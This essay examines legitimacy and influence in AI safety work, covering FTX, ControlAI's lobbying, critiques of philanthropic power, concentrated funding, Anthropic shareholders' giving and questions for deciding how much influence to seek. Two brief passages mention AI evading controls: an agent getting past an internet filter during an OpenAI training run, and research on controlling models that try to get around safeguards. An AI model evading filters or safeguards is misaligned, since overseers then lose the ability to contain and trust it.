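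Bankman-Fried may not have believed the philosophy he professed. Days after the collapse, the journalist Kelsey Piper asked him whether the "ethics stuff" was mostly a front, and he said a lot of it was, though not all. He also told her that his support for regulation had been "just PR". Kaplan concluded that Bankman-Fried made his political donations, which Fortune (2024) puts at over $93 million, to raise his own profile and influence. If he only pretended to be an altruist, FTX is a case of ambitious fraud and tells us little about what happens to sincere people who judge actions by their results.

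Even on a cynical reading, the philosophy did some damage. It gave Ellison a reason to accept things she recognised as wrong, and it gave outsiders a flattering explanation for his appetite for risk. It also set no firm limit on his actions. Someone who treats stealing as one harm among many can always find a benefit large enough to outweigh it, especially when he estimates both himself.

Christiano's argument would not have stopped Bankman-Fried either. It relies on other people seeing through a dishonest person, so someone who bets on not getting caught can accept everything Christiano says about reputation and still steal. For years hardly anybody saw through Bankman-Fried, and Kaplan said Bankman-Fried knew what he was doing was wrong but "made a very bad bet about the likelihood of getting caught" (The Spokesman-Review, *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction*).

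Weak oversight is the explanation that requires the least guesswork about Bankman-Fried's motives. John Ray, who took over FTX in bankruptcy and had overseen the liquidation of Enron, told the court that he had never seen such a complete failure of corporate controls. If a separate company had held customers' deposits, or an independent board had checked where they went, Bankman-Fried could not easily have spent them, whether he was a sincere utilitarian or a fraud. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that former colleagues had warned leading effective altruists about his conduct from 2018 onwards. Those warnings were a reason to ask harder questions before accepting his money and letting him become one of the movement's best-known representatives, even though they weren't about the later theft of deposits.

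His case therefore supports firm rules more than it supports better calculation. He also did nearly the opposite of what Weber and Walzer asked of a leader with dirty hands. At his sentencing he said he had failed his customers, but he dwelt on the mistake of handing over the company in bankruptcy and kept blaming other people.

### Did caution keep politicians in the dark?

Some people in AI policy think caution has made their colleagues less honest, whereas the FTX case makes honesty look like the cautious choice. Gabriel Alfour designed the lobbying plan of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against developing superintelligence. In *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, Alfour (2026) argues that for a decade people in AI safety kept finding clever reasons not to tell the public and politicians that AI might cause human extinction. He says they feared the subject was outside the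 "Overton window", the range of ideas that people will take seriously, and recommended talking about current problems instead. Alfour thinks avoiding the subject also suited a community with many friends in AI companies.

ControlAI tried speaking plainly to lawmakers. By February 2026, it had briefed more than 150 in Britain in little more than a year, and 112 supported its campaign. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Miotti, 2026) put the number of lawmakers briefed by March at 279 across several countries, along with more than 90 congressional offices in the United States. A favourable assessment, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, counted 125 supporters after sixteen months, two debates in the House of Lords and an amendment to a government bill in the Commons. About three full-time advisers did the briefing, so each won two to three supporters a month on average.

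These figures are good evidence that politicians will listen to talk of extinction, but weaker evidence that they will do much about it. One of Alfour's readers counted only 35 of the 112 as members of the House of Commons, which has 650. The others sat in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish assemblies. The reader looked up five of the MPs and found that only one had spoken about superintelligence. A motion on the dangers of AI chatbots had drawn support from 33 MPs the same month, so the 35 signatures may mainly reflect a general dislike of AI.

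The wording also makes the statement easier to sign. Lawmakers who support it acknowledge that Nobel laureates, scientists and heads of AI companies have called preventing extinction a global priority, but they don't have to say that they expect extinction themselves. They do endorse the claim that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and they call for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. That is a serious request, but milder than the worldwide ban on superintelligence that ControlAI argues for in its American briefings.

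Alfour replied that he wanted to show that the experts who had predicted failure were wrong, not to give a full report on ControlAI's results. On that narrower point, he has the stronger argument. It is much less clear whether plain speaking achieves more than quieter work, such as getting more money for the British government's AI Security Institute. Nobody has compared a hundred briefings about extinction with a hundred about something milder. Another reader thought that attention and information might be enough to get a politician's signature, but that politicians would have to be really convinced to pass a law that costs companies a lot of money.

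### Tact, silence and deception

Alfour's complaint covers several kinds of behaviour that deserve different answers. A speaker can choose where to begin without hiding what she thinks. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* credits ControlAI's success with parliamentarians, but argues that campaigners who want the public to write letters and vote should start with what people already care about. Somebody who begins with job losses and later explains her fear of extinction is being tactful, because her listeners still hear her full view and can judge it.

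Silence is harder to judge. People who work on AI policy and believe in the risk of extinction don't always have to say so, although Alfour thinks they have a duty to make it abundantly clear. An engineer who helps a ministry test models for security flaws doesn't have to volunteer her views on extinction, because the tests are useful whatever she believes. But if she recommends a licensing law mainly because she fears extinction, and tells the minister only about fraud, he can't judge whether the law is a sensible response to the problem. A good test is whether he would feel misled if he later learned her real reason. If he asks her directly what worries her and she evades the question, she is deceiving him, because her answer leaves him with a false belief.

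ControlAI has faced this accusation itself. Before it focused on extinction, it ran a campaign against deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or recordings of real people. Oliver Habryka called the campaign misleading, said it relied on cherry-picked statistics, and guessed that ControlAI's real aim was to slow AI down. Alfour denied misleading anyone. He pointed out that people use deepfakes for fraud and to make sexual images of others without their consent, and that most of the public finds this abhorrent. He also wrote that ControlAI had begun with short campaigns on several subjects partly to get its funding started.

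Checking the statistics could settle only part of that dispute. A campaign can be accurate about deepfakes and still mislead its supporters if its organisers want the law for another, undisclosed reason. Habryka could do little more than guess at the motive, as is true of any outsider. If ControlAI did have a second reason, it could have added a sentence to the campaign page saying that it also worried about much more powerful AI, so that supporters knew what else they might be helping to bring about.

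## What entitles a private group to shape decisions that affect everyone?

A campaign group can be open about all its reasons and still have no right to decide for other people. Suppose a chemist secretly adds fluoride to her town's water and saves thousands of teeth. She still had no authority to do it. A town council that votes for fluoride after a public debate does have that authority, even if the fluoride turns out to be a waste of money.

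Legitimacy in this sense is a right to exercise power. It differs from public approval, since a court can legitimately acquit a defendant whom most people want in prison. Social scientists often use the word to mean that people accept a body's power, and Ngo's advice to seek legitimacy was largely about that acceptance. But a good publicity campaign can win a group acceptance without giving it any right to decide.

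### Power that its holder uses kindly

Republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy unrelated to the American party, holds that power can wrong people even when its holder treats them well. Philip Pettit set out the modern version in *Republicanism* (1997). A slave with a kind master may do whatever he likes all his life, but only because the master lets him, so he is still unfree. Pettit calls this domination, meaning that one person can interfere in another's life at will. Laws, courts and elections can make power acceptable by giving the people under it some control over its use.

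David Blunt's *Effective Altruism, Longtermism, and the Problem of Arbitrary Power*, written after the collapse of FTX, applies this idea to effective altruists. Blunt imagines a billionaire who offers you a much better life than you could otherwise have, on condition that you become his slave. The billionaire has a good reputation and promises to use his power only for your benefit. Blunt would refuse, because he thinks people have a right to some control over the institutions that shape their lives, and that a right which depends on someone else's whims is only a privilege.

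Blunt tests this on the Gates Foundation, which spends about $5 billion a year, an amount comparable to Australia's foreign aid. The foundation paid for vaccine research and prepared for a pandemic long before Covid-19, and he accepts that it could be more farsighted than governments because it has fewer constraints. But people also praise dictators for getting things done, and Blunt doesn't think an occasional good emperor makes up for the terrible ones. He finds few constraints in the work of William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, beyond a rule against doing harm. Blunt compares that rule to a doctor's oath with no professional body to enforce it.

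He thinks longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future is a major moral priority, makes matters worse. If humanity's survival is at stake, any limit on the people trying to save it can seem dispensable. Dictators justify suspending the law in the same way, by pointing to an emergency.

The comparison with slavery exaggerates the power of most donors. Unlike a slave, who can't leave, a family can turn down a free mosquito net and be no worse off than before. Domination is a more serious charge when people depend on a donor and have no alternative, or when they can't escape the effects of a group's actions. An AI company that exposes everyone to a risk of catastrophe without asking them fits the definition better than a foundation that pays for research. Someone who accepts Blunt's theory therefore has a reason to want AI companies restrained, and may welcome funding for the campaign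 to restrain them.

### Reich, Saunders-Hastings, and Cremer and Kemp

The political theorist Rob Reich argued in *Just Giving* (2018) that large foundations are unusually unaccountable. A company that sells bad products loses customers and a bad politician can lose an election, but a foundation has no customers or voters. Its grantees hope for another grant, so they seldom criticise it. American law also lets foundations last forever and subsidises them through the tax system. If a donor who pays tax at 37% deducts a $1 million gift, her tax bill falls by $370,000, so the public in effect pays more than a third of the gift, while she alone chooses its purpose. To answer Reich, a foundation would at least have to publish what it funds and why, and let outsiders examine the results.

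In *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), Emma Saunders-Hastings is concerned with the unequal relationships that generosity can create, so publishing the accounts would not satisfy her. Suppose a donor pays for a school on condition that it teaches her favourite curriculum. The donor is treating the parents and teachers as less able than she is to judge what the children need, which is paternalistic even if the curriculum is excellent. She also gets a bigger say in a public matter than her fellow citizens have. In practice, this criticism supports gifts with fewer conditions, more control for recipients, and donors who keep out of decisions that belong to public bodies. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI instead gave the donor some control over the recipient, because it came with a board seat.

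In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both studied catastrophic risks, criticised the usual definition of existential risk, which covers the permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. Under that definition, a peaceful society that chose never to develop very advanced technology might count as a catastrophe. Most people have never been asked whether they agree, and Cremer and Kemp thought that the few who had decided what counts as an existential risk were too alike in background and outlook to speak for everyone else.

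They wanted researchers to separate the study of human extinction from the question of what future is worth having, bring in a wider range of people, and give the public a part in deciding which risks to take. The public could take part through a citizens' assembly, whose members are chosen by lot and hear evidence before they vote. Cremer also proposed protection for whistle-blowers and internal checks and balances in effective altruist organisations. Blunt supported these proposals and complained that nobody had adopted them.

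A citizens' assembly might well make worse decisions than the specialists, which would count against it if legitimacy depended only on results. But because the specialists are similar to one another, they are also more likely to make the same mistakes.

### Who pays for work on AI risk?

AI safety funding is a good test of these criticisms because most of the money comes from very few people. The best recent figures are in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, an online funding platform that last updated it on 1 November. The table gives the bulletin's estimates in millions of dollars.

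| Funder | Gave in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 |

By these figures, Coefficient gave about 72% of the total in 2025 and will give about 54% in 2026. The estimates are rough. Some money is counted twice because funders give to each other, and Coefficient's 2025 figure includes $85 million from a fund that also covers other catastrophic risks. Without that fund, its 2025 share would be 67%.

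Most of Coefficient's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Moskovitz has also begun to fund the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which used to be an alternative to Coefficient. The fund had always relied on Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, but Moskovitz supplied $29 million of the $63 million in its main round for 2026. The field's funding is therefore less varied than the number of organisations suggests.

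Few people decide where the money goes. Manifund counts 43 grantmaking staff on Coefficient's AI teams, which works out to about $23 million per person this year. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI governance at Coefficient, expected a new recruit to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. He wrote that some of these jobs suit people straight out of university and named four colleagues as examples. A reader replied that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. They are the sort of people Cremer and Kemp had in mind, though four is too small a sample to show a pattern.

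In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026), Jack Lewars, who advises large donors, judges whether a funder is too dominant by asking whether anyone else could become a grantee's main funder if the current one withdrew. For many of Coefficient's grantees, he thinks the answer is no. He has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient would think of an idea. The staff were adjusting their plans to suit Coefficient, though it had not forbidden anything or attended the meetings. This is the most convincing example of domination in the debate, and it doesn't require anyone at Coefficient to behave badly.

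Lewars would rather have several large funders, though he admits he has a stake in this because he runs an advisory business and a small fund. He concedes that more funders would worsen the unilateralist's curse, but he expects fewer than fifteen large ones and thinks the danger would therefore be small. Yet if fifteen funders each had an independent 10% chance of misjudging a harmful project, there would be a 79% chance that at least one would back it. Lewars's better answer is that funders can share their assessments with each other. The Survival and Flourishing Fund tried something similar in 2026, when it asked nine outside organisations for non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants.

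### What Good Ventures would not fund

In June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of smaller causes, which made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking, because its leaders lacked the time and energy to engage with so many. The announcement showed grantees how much they depended on Good Ventures. Alexander Berger, the head of Open Philanthropy, apologised to the grantees in *An update from Good Ventures* (2024) and called such heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk.

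Neither announcement fully listed the causes Good Ventures had stopped funding, so readers tried to compile a list. They named work on wild animals, insects and other invertebrates, and digital minds (whether AI systems could deserve moral concern). Good Ventures also stopped funding organisations that build the rationalist community around LessWrong, including their other projects, so Open Philanthropy could not fund Lightcone. Rethink Priorities, a research group, lost support for its work on animals and believed it had also lost considerable support for its work on digital minds. Another foundation took over funding for its insect research, but other projects had no secure funding.

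Moskovitz said in the discussion that grants burdened him in ways beyond the money. He had to defend his choices, and he was anxious about retaliation for his political work. After years of thought, he was still not convinced by insect welfare, and he preferred that someone who felt strongly about it take over. These are good reasons to stop giving. No researcher has a right to Moskovitz's money, and he can hardly be blamed for the lack of other billionaire donors. But when one person supplies most of a field's money, his private doubts can determine which questions anyone studies.

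Policy work on the political right was more disputed. Muehlhauser confirmed in *lukeprog's quick takes* that Good Ventures did not think it was the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He said this made little difference, because other donors had millions of dollars available and his team had found few proposals worth funding. Oliver Habryka of Lightcone answered that the exclusion discouraged people from starting groups to do this work. The shortage of good proposals is consistent with both accounts. Another reader argued that a funder this large should say plainly what it will not pay for, so that others can fill the gap.

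Habryka went further in the podcast episode *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, claiming that projects had to be obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation because Open Philanthropy's staff didn't have enough contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts warned that the episode was one-sided. But Moskovitz accepted in the 2024 discussion that his decisions were having a chilling effect, which he had not intended and wanted to reduce.

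In October 2025 Good Ventures became willing to fund work on digital minds again and agreed to consider more right-of-centre policy work, case by case. This was good news for the people affected, but they had no more control over the decision to reopen these areas than over the decision to close them.

### Giving by Anthropic's shareholders

Moskovitz may soon be one of the smaller donors. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. According to NDTV, Dario Amodei has said that employees also pledged shares worth billions of dollars and that the company is matching them.

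Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026) puts the founders' pledges at $37.8 billion, based on Anthropic's February valuation of $380 billion and an estimate that each founder owns about 1.8% of the company. By June the valuation had reached $965 billion (Fortune, 2026). If the founders' stakes had stayed the same, their pledges would then have been worth about $97 billion. Giving away 1% of that each year would match Coefficient's expected spending on AI safety in 2026.

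Much of the money may arrive late or go to other causes, such as malaria. Shares can also fall, and people who become very rich often give little at first. But even a small part of the money would transform AI safety, and the donors would own shares in a company that the field is supposed to watch.

Suppose a founder with $17 billion in shares considers giving $10 million to a campaign for a pause in AI development. If the grant has a 1% chance of causing a pause that takes 10% off the value of her shares, her expected loss is $17 million, more than the grant. Even an unselfish founder would feel this pressure, since she would have given most of the lost wealth to charity. She might sincerely conclude that other AI safety work is a better use of her money.

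Anthropic seems aware of the danger among its staff. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the company was aiming for a $2 trillion stock market flotation and asking job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless.

The conflict is sharpest for organisations that check Anthropic's work. Anthropic's current scaling policy recommends review by independent bodies with no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei and led the work on that policy, has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the non-profits best placed to do these reviews. Transformer reports that those non-profits have different rules on funding. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, refuses money from AI companies, their executives, and anyone it works with directly on major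 decisions about risk. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published rules on gifts from the companies' employees.

Groups that want to stop AI development may simply receive less. The head of PauseAI's American branch has already accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. That is only an accusation, and Coefficient may just think that PauseAI would spend the money badly. But such suspicions will be harder to dispel when the donor works at Anthropic. (Transformer has an interest here too, because Coefficient is its main funder.)

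Some funders have tried to remove the conflict. According to Manifund, Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient said in October 2026 that when it and Good Ventures invest in AI companies, they will by default donate the shares to a malaria charity. The OpenAI Foundation can't easily do the same, because its wealth is largely its stake in OpenAI. It plans to fund research on AI model safety, but AI safety groups have no way to apply, and by November it had not published a list of its grants in this area.

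### Foundations as a place for experiments

Reich himself offers the best defence of large foundations. A company has to make a profit and a politician needs results before the next election, but a foundation can pay for an experiment that takes thirty years and will probably fail. If the experiment works, the public can decide whether to take it over. Andrew Carnegie, for example, paid for library buildings only if the town provided a site and promised to cover the running costs, so a town that didn't want a library could refuse.

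This defence works well for research on AI risk. According to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), the funder supported Redwood's early work on keeping AI models under control even if they try to get around their safeguards, and the British government's AI Security Institute now does such work too. The institute was free to ignore the idea and can drop it if it proves useless.

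The defence is weaker for policy fellows in Washington. A senator can refuse or dismiss a fellow, but while the fellow is there, the people who should be judging the experiment are getting advice from someone the experimenter pays. And nobody can run a trial of superintelligence and then let the public decide whether to keep it, because a company that succeeds in building it has already made that decision for everyone.

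### Speaking for people who have no vote

Longtermists can also point out that most of the people a democracy affects can't vote, because they haven't been born. Governments neglect rare disasters even when living voters are in danger. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, a politician who ignores it for a four-year term has a 96% chance of finishing that term before it happens. Over fifty years, the chance that it happens is about 39%. Somebody should speak up about such risks, and a donor who doesn't need votes is well placed to fund that work.

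But nobody appointed these donors, and future people can't dismiss a representative who gets their interests wrong. One group may say that future people want a halt to AI, and another that they want the cures AI could bring. A public official can do some of the work of representing them instead. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who can review what public bodies do and make recommendations but can't overrule them. A private group has good grounds to publish research on behalf of future people, or to ask a parliament for a commissioner like the Welsh one. It has much weaker grounds to take control of a technology in their name, since this could leave them with fewer choices.

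### Advocacy as part of democracy

Blunt's critics could also answer that persuading people is not domination. Churches, trade unions and companies lobby, and nobody needs the public's permission to publish an argument or write to a minister. If people needed permission, small groups could never warn of dangers the majority hadn't noticed yet. On this view, donors who pay for research and transparent campaigns are using the same freedom as everyone else, and elected politicians still make the decision.

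That fully answers anyone who thinks private groups should keep quiet, but it doesn't fully answer Saunders-Hastings, because a billionaire can pay for many voices at once. A senator who hears the same advice from seven of the ten think tanks she consults may take it as seven independent opinions, even though one donor funds all seven. It would help her if the think tanks disclosed their funding, and it would help more if they had separate funders.

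Coefficient Giving agrees that too much of the money comes from it and says other donors could correct its blind spots. It also says policy groups have more influence when their donors share their politics, so a conservative group does better with conservative money. Coefficient advises more than twenty individual donors, who make their own decisions and, according to Muehlhauser, decline most of the recommendations they get. Still, a senator who checked where the money came from would not learn that the same advisers had suggested several of the grants.

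Placing staff in government is further from ordinary advocacy, though the official in charge can still say no. Building a dangerous technology isn't advocacy, because the developer doesn't need to persuade the people it puts at risk.

### Compared with whom?

People who work on AI risk often reply that if they stepped back, AI companies and security agencies would make the decisions, rather than a citizens' assembly, and would face less outside criticism. AI safety also receives little money by the standards of philanthropy. Coefficient Giving estimated that donors gave about twenty times as much to climate work in 2023 as to AI safety in 2024. Closing Good Ventures would remove a source of unaccountable power, but it would also weaken many of the groups that study and criticise AI companies.

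This strongly supports having such funders, but gives little reason to leave them as they are. The same funder could realistically operate under better rules. It could tell grantees in advance which subjects it won't fund, give them a year or two of money when it withdraws, and let somebody outside the organisation hear complaints. Many of Coefficient's leading grantees already want to get less than half of their money from any one source. A funder could adopt all of these measures and still back research that a government has neglected.

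The reply that a less careful group would otherwise take the lead is least reassuring when it comes from an AI developer. Anthropic and its competitors can each make this claim, and some of them will be right, but the public has no say whichever company wins. A developer that believes the argument could support a law that lets a public regulator stop any company's training runs, including the developer's own. The people exposed to the risk would then have some control over all the companies.

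## How can an organisation decide how much influence to seek, and of what kind?

Until a public regulator can block their plans, AI developers have to judge those plans themselves, as funders and campaign groups already do. There is no formula for this, but an organisation can draw some questions from the arguments about resistance, corruption, acting alone, honesty and legitimacy, and ask them before it accepts a gift, places staff in a ministry or founds a company.

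- Does the step increase our own power, or other people's ability to understand the risk and decide what to do?
- Would we accept the same method from our opponents?
- Can we undo it?
- What is the influence for, and by when will we use it?
- Who can overrule the person who holds it?
- Would someone else do it as well?

### Understanding or power?

Oliver Habryka offered a test of this kind in March 2026, while discussing which capacity-building does harm. He asks whether a programme mostly sends people to places where they will have reasons to build more powerful AI or gain power themselves, or mostly to places where their main incentive is to help others form accurate beliefs about what is happening. He expects many exceptions among individual programmes.

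A workshop that teaches journalists how companies evaluate their models does well on this test, while a course that prepares graduates for jobs at those companies does badly. Policy fellowships in Washington are harder to judge, because a fellow helps a senator understand AI but also gives the funder's network a colleague in the senator's office. It may help to ask who is likely to employ the fellow next, since a fellow has a reason to please the funder if most of those employers also rely on it.

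Habryka calls this test the best short version he has, but it doesn't cover everything. For example, an engineer who makes a laboratory harder to break into does useful work without improving anyone's understanding. The test also favours Habryka's own organisation, LessWrong, which exists to help people make sense of things, although he may have chosen that work because he believed in the test.

### Would we accept it from our opponents?

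A donor who pays for fellows in Congress can imagine that the investors behind Leading the Future, the network that campaigned for light regulation, had placed as many fellows in the same offices. If she would want to know who was paying them, she should publish who pays her own fellows. She can still think her side is right, because the comparison is only of methods. Voters get a debate when both sides publish research, but nobody knows whom to trust if both hide their funding.

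An organisation can easily cheat by describing its method so that only its own side fits. "Private advice from people who care about safety" sounds acceptable, but opponents would presumably call their own work private advice from people who care about progress. The description should leave out the motive, which outsiders can't see anyway.

### Can we undo it, and when will we use it?

Two decisions by Anthropic in November 2026 differ greatly in how easily it can reverse them. On 19 November it began trading on the stock market, after raising $81 billion in the largest flotation on record. It can't realistically give that money back, and its new shareholders will keep expecting a return. Eleven days later Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment (WPXI,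 *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic can end that delay whenever it likes. Because the flotation is harder to reverse, it needed more scrutiny beforehand, though that doesn't make it a mistake.

The delay is also a rare example of a company doing what it said it wanted its position for. Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up nearly half of it, though whether that is enough is debatable.

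Most groups never say what would count as using their influence. A group that builds capacity can always find a reason to build for one more year, as the timing model showed, so it should write down a purpose and a date while it is still small. A campaign that is hiring to support a bill expected next year could say now what its staff will do if the bill passes, and whether it will close if the bill fails.

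### Who can overrule the holder?

Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal law on AI in 2026. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours criticised it in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, mainly because few people could have used it to stop a developer. Only the Commerce Secretary could have asked a court to halt training, and only one federal court in Washington could have heard the request. The government would have had to prove an imminent risk and show that nothing milder would work, and the order would have expired after 45 days. The draft would also have barred states from requiring safety plans or independent evaluations. Wiblin thinks Anthropic also intended to remove the states' power to halt a dangerous model, though the leaked wording did not do so.

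Wiblin accepted that Anthropic had a reason to keep federal powers narrow. Some members of the Trump administration were hostile to the company and might have used broad powers to extract political concessions from it. But he pointed out that the law could have let state attorneys general go to the same court. More people could then have challenged a developer, and they would still have had to convince a judge. Amodei admitted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, but put this down to communication. The company said it would rewrite the part about state laws.

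Wiblin also complained that the secrecy made it hard for anyone inside or outside Anthropic to object. Anthropic would probably have made the same complaint if Meta had circulated a draft this way.

### Would someone else do it as well?

People often look for a job that nobody else would do, because all the good they do in it then seems to be due to them. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* calls this "single-player" thinking and warns that it goes wrong in a community whose members respond to each other. If someone takes a post that a colleague would have filled just as well, the colleague is free to do other work that also has value.

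Suppose Ann would do 8 units of good as a researcher or 6 running a policy office, while Ben would do 7 or 2. Ann is better at both jobs. If she takes the research post because she does more good there than in the office, Ben runs the office and they achieve 10 units in total. If they swap jobs, they achieve 13.

When a post carries power, a group has a further reason to leave it to an equally good candidate, especially one from outside its usual circle, because the same few people then hold fewer of the important positions. But people tend to underrate whoever would replace them. A group that says nobody else would be as careful should be able to name the likely alternative and say what that person would do worse.

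### When the questions conflict

A step that many people can overrule will usually be slow, and a group that keeps all its options open may miss its own deadline. Publishing a discovery helps other people understand a risk, but publication cannot be undone, as with the horsepox genome. Groups usually settle these conflicts by saying the matter is urgent.

Urgency is a much stronger reason to skip consultation when a mistake can be undone. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a step is a mistake, and that a month of consultation would reveal it. If the mistake would do 50 units of permanent harm, consultation prevents 10 units on average, and the group should skip it only if a month's delay would do more harm than that. If the group could undo the mistake with a loss of only 2 units, consultation prevents an average loss of just 0.4, so even a slight loss from waiting would justify going ahead.

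OpenAI was right to stop a training run without consulting anybody in September, after an agent got past its internet filter, because it could always start the run again. Founding an AI company because time is short is different, since the founders can't later remove the competitor they have created. Believing that the stakes are enormous doesn't settle whether to found one either, because higher stakes make both mistakes and delay more harmful.

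The deadline should ideally be one that outsiders can see, such as a vote in parliament. A group that relies on its own forecast of when AI will become dangerous can find that there is never time to consult. Urgency is hardly ever a reason for permanent secrecy, because the group can explain a decision a week later without having delayed it.

### A gift that would triple an institute's size

In a hypothetical case, a donor offers an AI policy institute enough money to triple its size. If the institute refuses, its work is worth 1. If it accepts the whole gift and stays independent, its work is worth 3. If it accepts the whole gift and shapes its advice to suit the donor, its work is worth −2, because officials who trust it will be misled. The institute could also accept a third of the money on published conditions. Its work would then be worth 1.6 if it stayed independent and 0 if it did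 not, and the risk of losing its independence would be a quarter of the risk with the whole gift.

Let p be the chance that the institute loses its independence if it accepts everything. The expected values are

full gift: 3(1 − p) − 2p = 3 − 5p

a third of the gift: 1.6(1 − p/4) = 1.6 − 0.4p

refusal: 1.

| p | Full gift | A third, with conditions | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5 | 1.56 | 1 |
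| 20% | 2.0 | 1.52 | 1 |
| 30% | 1.5 | 1.48 | 1 |
| 40% | 1.0 | 1.44 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.40 | 1 |

The institute should take the full gift only if p is below about 30%. Above that, it should take a third of it. With these numbers, it should never refuse outright.

The people who estimate p all gain from a low estimate. The director gets a larger institute, the researchers get colleagues and secure jobs, and the donor's adviser gets a grant to report. If the true risk is 50% and they put it at 10%, they will take the full gift and end up with 0.5 instead of 1.4. Overestimating the risk can be about as harmful. If the true risk is 10% and they put it at 50%, they get 1.56 instead of 2.5. The institute should therefore correct for the expected bias towards low estimates without simply assuming the worst. If people in this position usually guess half the true risk, the institute should take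 the whole gift only when its own estimate is below about 15%.

An estimate from somebody who doesn't gain, such as a former employee who now works in another field, would be better still. A rival institute would be a poor choice, because it may prefer a high figure. The staff could also agree on what would count as losing independence before they learn how much money is on offer. They should use their average estimate, not the most likely figure. If they think the risk is probably 10% but allow one chance in three that it is 80%, the average is about 33%, which is enough to change the decision.

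Taking a third of the money is attractive only because it lowers the risk. If the smaller gift and its conditions didn't reduce the risk, a third would be worth 1.6 − 1.6p and would never be the best choice. The institute should then take everything if p is below 40% and nothing if p is higher. The case for a compromise therefore depends on choosing safeguards that work.

### Closing dates and conditions on gifts

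A foundation that has to spend all its money by a fixed date can't hold power for ever. The American manufacturer John M. Olin wanted his foundation to close within about a generation of his death because he feared that later trustees would abandon his aims. He died in 1982, and the foundation closed in 2005 after paying for much of the early growth of the conservative legal movement.

A closing date limits how long a foundation has power but can increase how much it has until then. The Gates Foundation gave away about $100 billion in its first 25 years. In 2025 it announced that it would spend another $200 billion and close in 2045, which raises its average spending from $4 billion a year to $10 billion. It had previously planned to close twenty years after its founder's death, so a donor can change a closing date. Closing can also hurt grantees. When Atlantic Philanthropies stopped making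 grants in 2016, many of the Irish groups that had depended on it struggled to replace the money.

Written conditions on a gift can bar the donor from, for instance, choosing staff or seeing research before publication. If the institute publishes them, outsiders can notice a breach. Conditions can also give the donor influence, as happened at Yale. In 2006, two donors gave $17.5 million to endow its programme in grand strategy, under an agreement that provided for an outside advisory board. For years nobody set the board up. Then a teacher on the programme published an article about preventing another Donald Trump, one of the donors complained, and Yale agreed to create the board. The programme's director, Beverly Gage, resigned in 2021, and Yale's president apologised for how much the donors had interfered.

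Yale already had the money, but an institute that receives its gift in yearly instalments may be afraid to invoke even excellent conditions before the next payment, so it should ask for the money up front.

### Conflict-of-interest rules

A conflict-of-interest rule keeps people away from decisions in which they have a private stake. METR, for example, refuses money from AI companies. Such rules tend to fail through exemptions. The energy company Enron barred its officers from running businesses that traded with it, but in 1999 its board twice exempted the finance director, Andrew Fastow, on the understanding that other executives would check the deals. They hardly did, and Fastow made more than $30 million while his partnerships helped Enron hide its losses.

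The directors knew about the conflict, so disclosure alone did not help. An organisation could instead require someone outside its management to approve every exemption, and could publish each one with the reason.

### Plans published in advance

Outsiders can check an organisation against its plan only if they see the plan beforehand. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes this complaint about Anthropic's six-week delay. No outsider had seen the original November date, nobody outside will see when training starts, and Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough. The strongest evidence that the delay is real is the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, where it told investors of a delay of more than a month, because a false statement there could have legal consequences. Anthropic could have gone further by publishing, before it decided to wait, the start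 date and the standards it wanted to meet.

Anthropic has announced that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research meant to make later models more capable. It exempts work on safety, alignment and security, and decides for itself which work qualifies. Amodei wants Congress to impose a similar wait of 60 to 90 days on every leading developer.

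Publishing a plan isn't enough if nobody compares it with what happened. Medical journals expect researchers to register what a trial will measure before it starts, so that they can't later report only the flattering results. But when a team at Oxford compared 67 trials in leading journals with their plans, only nine had reported everything correctly. An institute that publishes its plans should therefore also name somebody to report on whether it kept to them.

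### Outside review

Anthropic let METR examine its internal data and interview its staff in 2026, and METR concluded that the company was improving its models at certain well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Outsiders could not have measured this, and its publication was uncomfortable for Anthropic.

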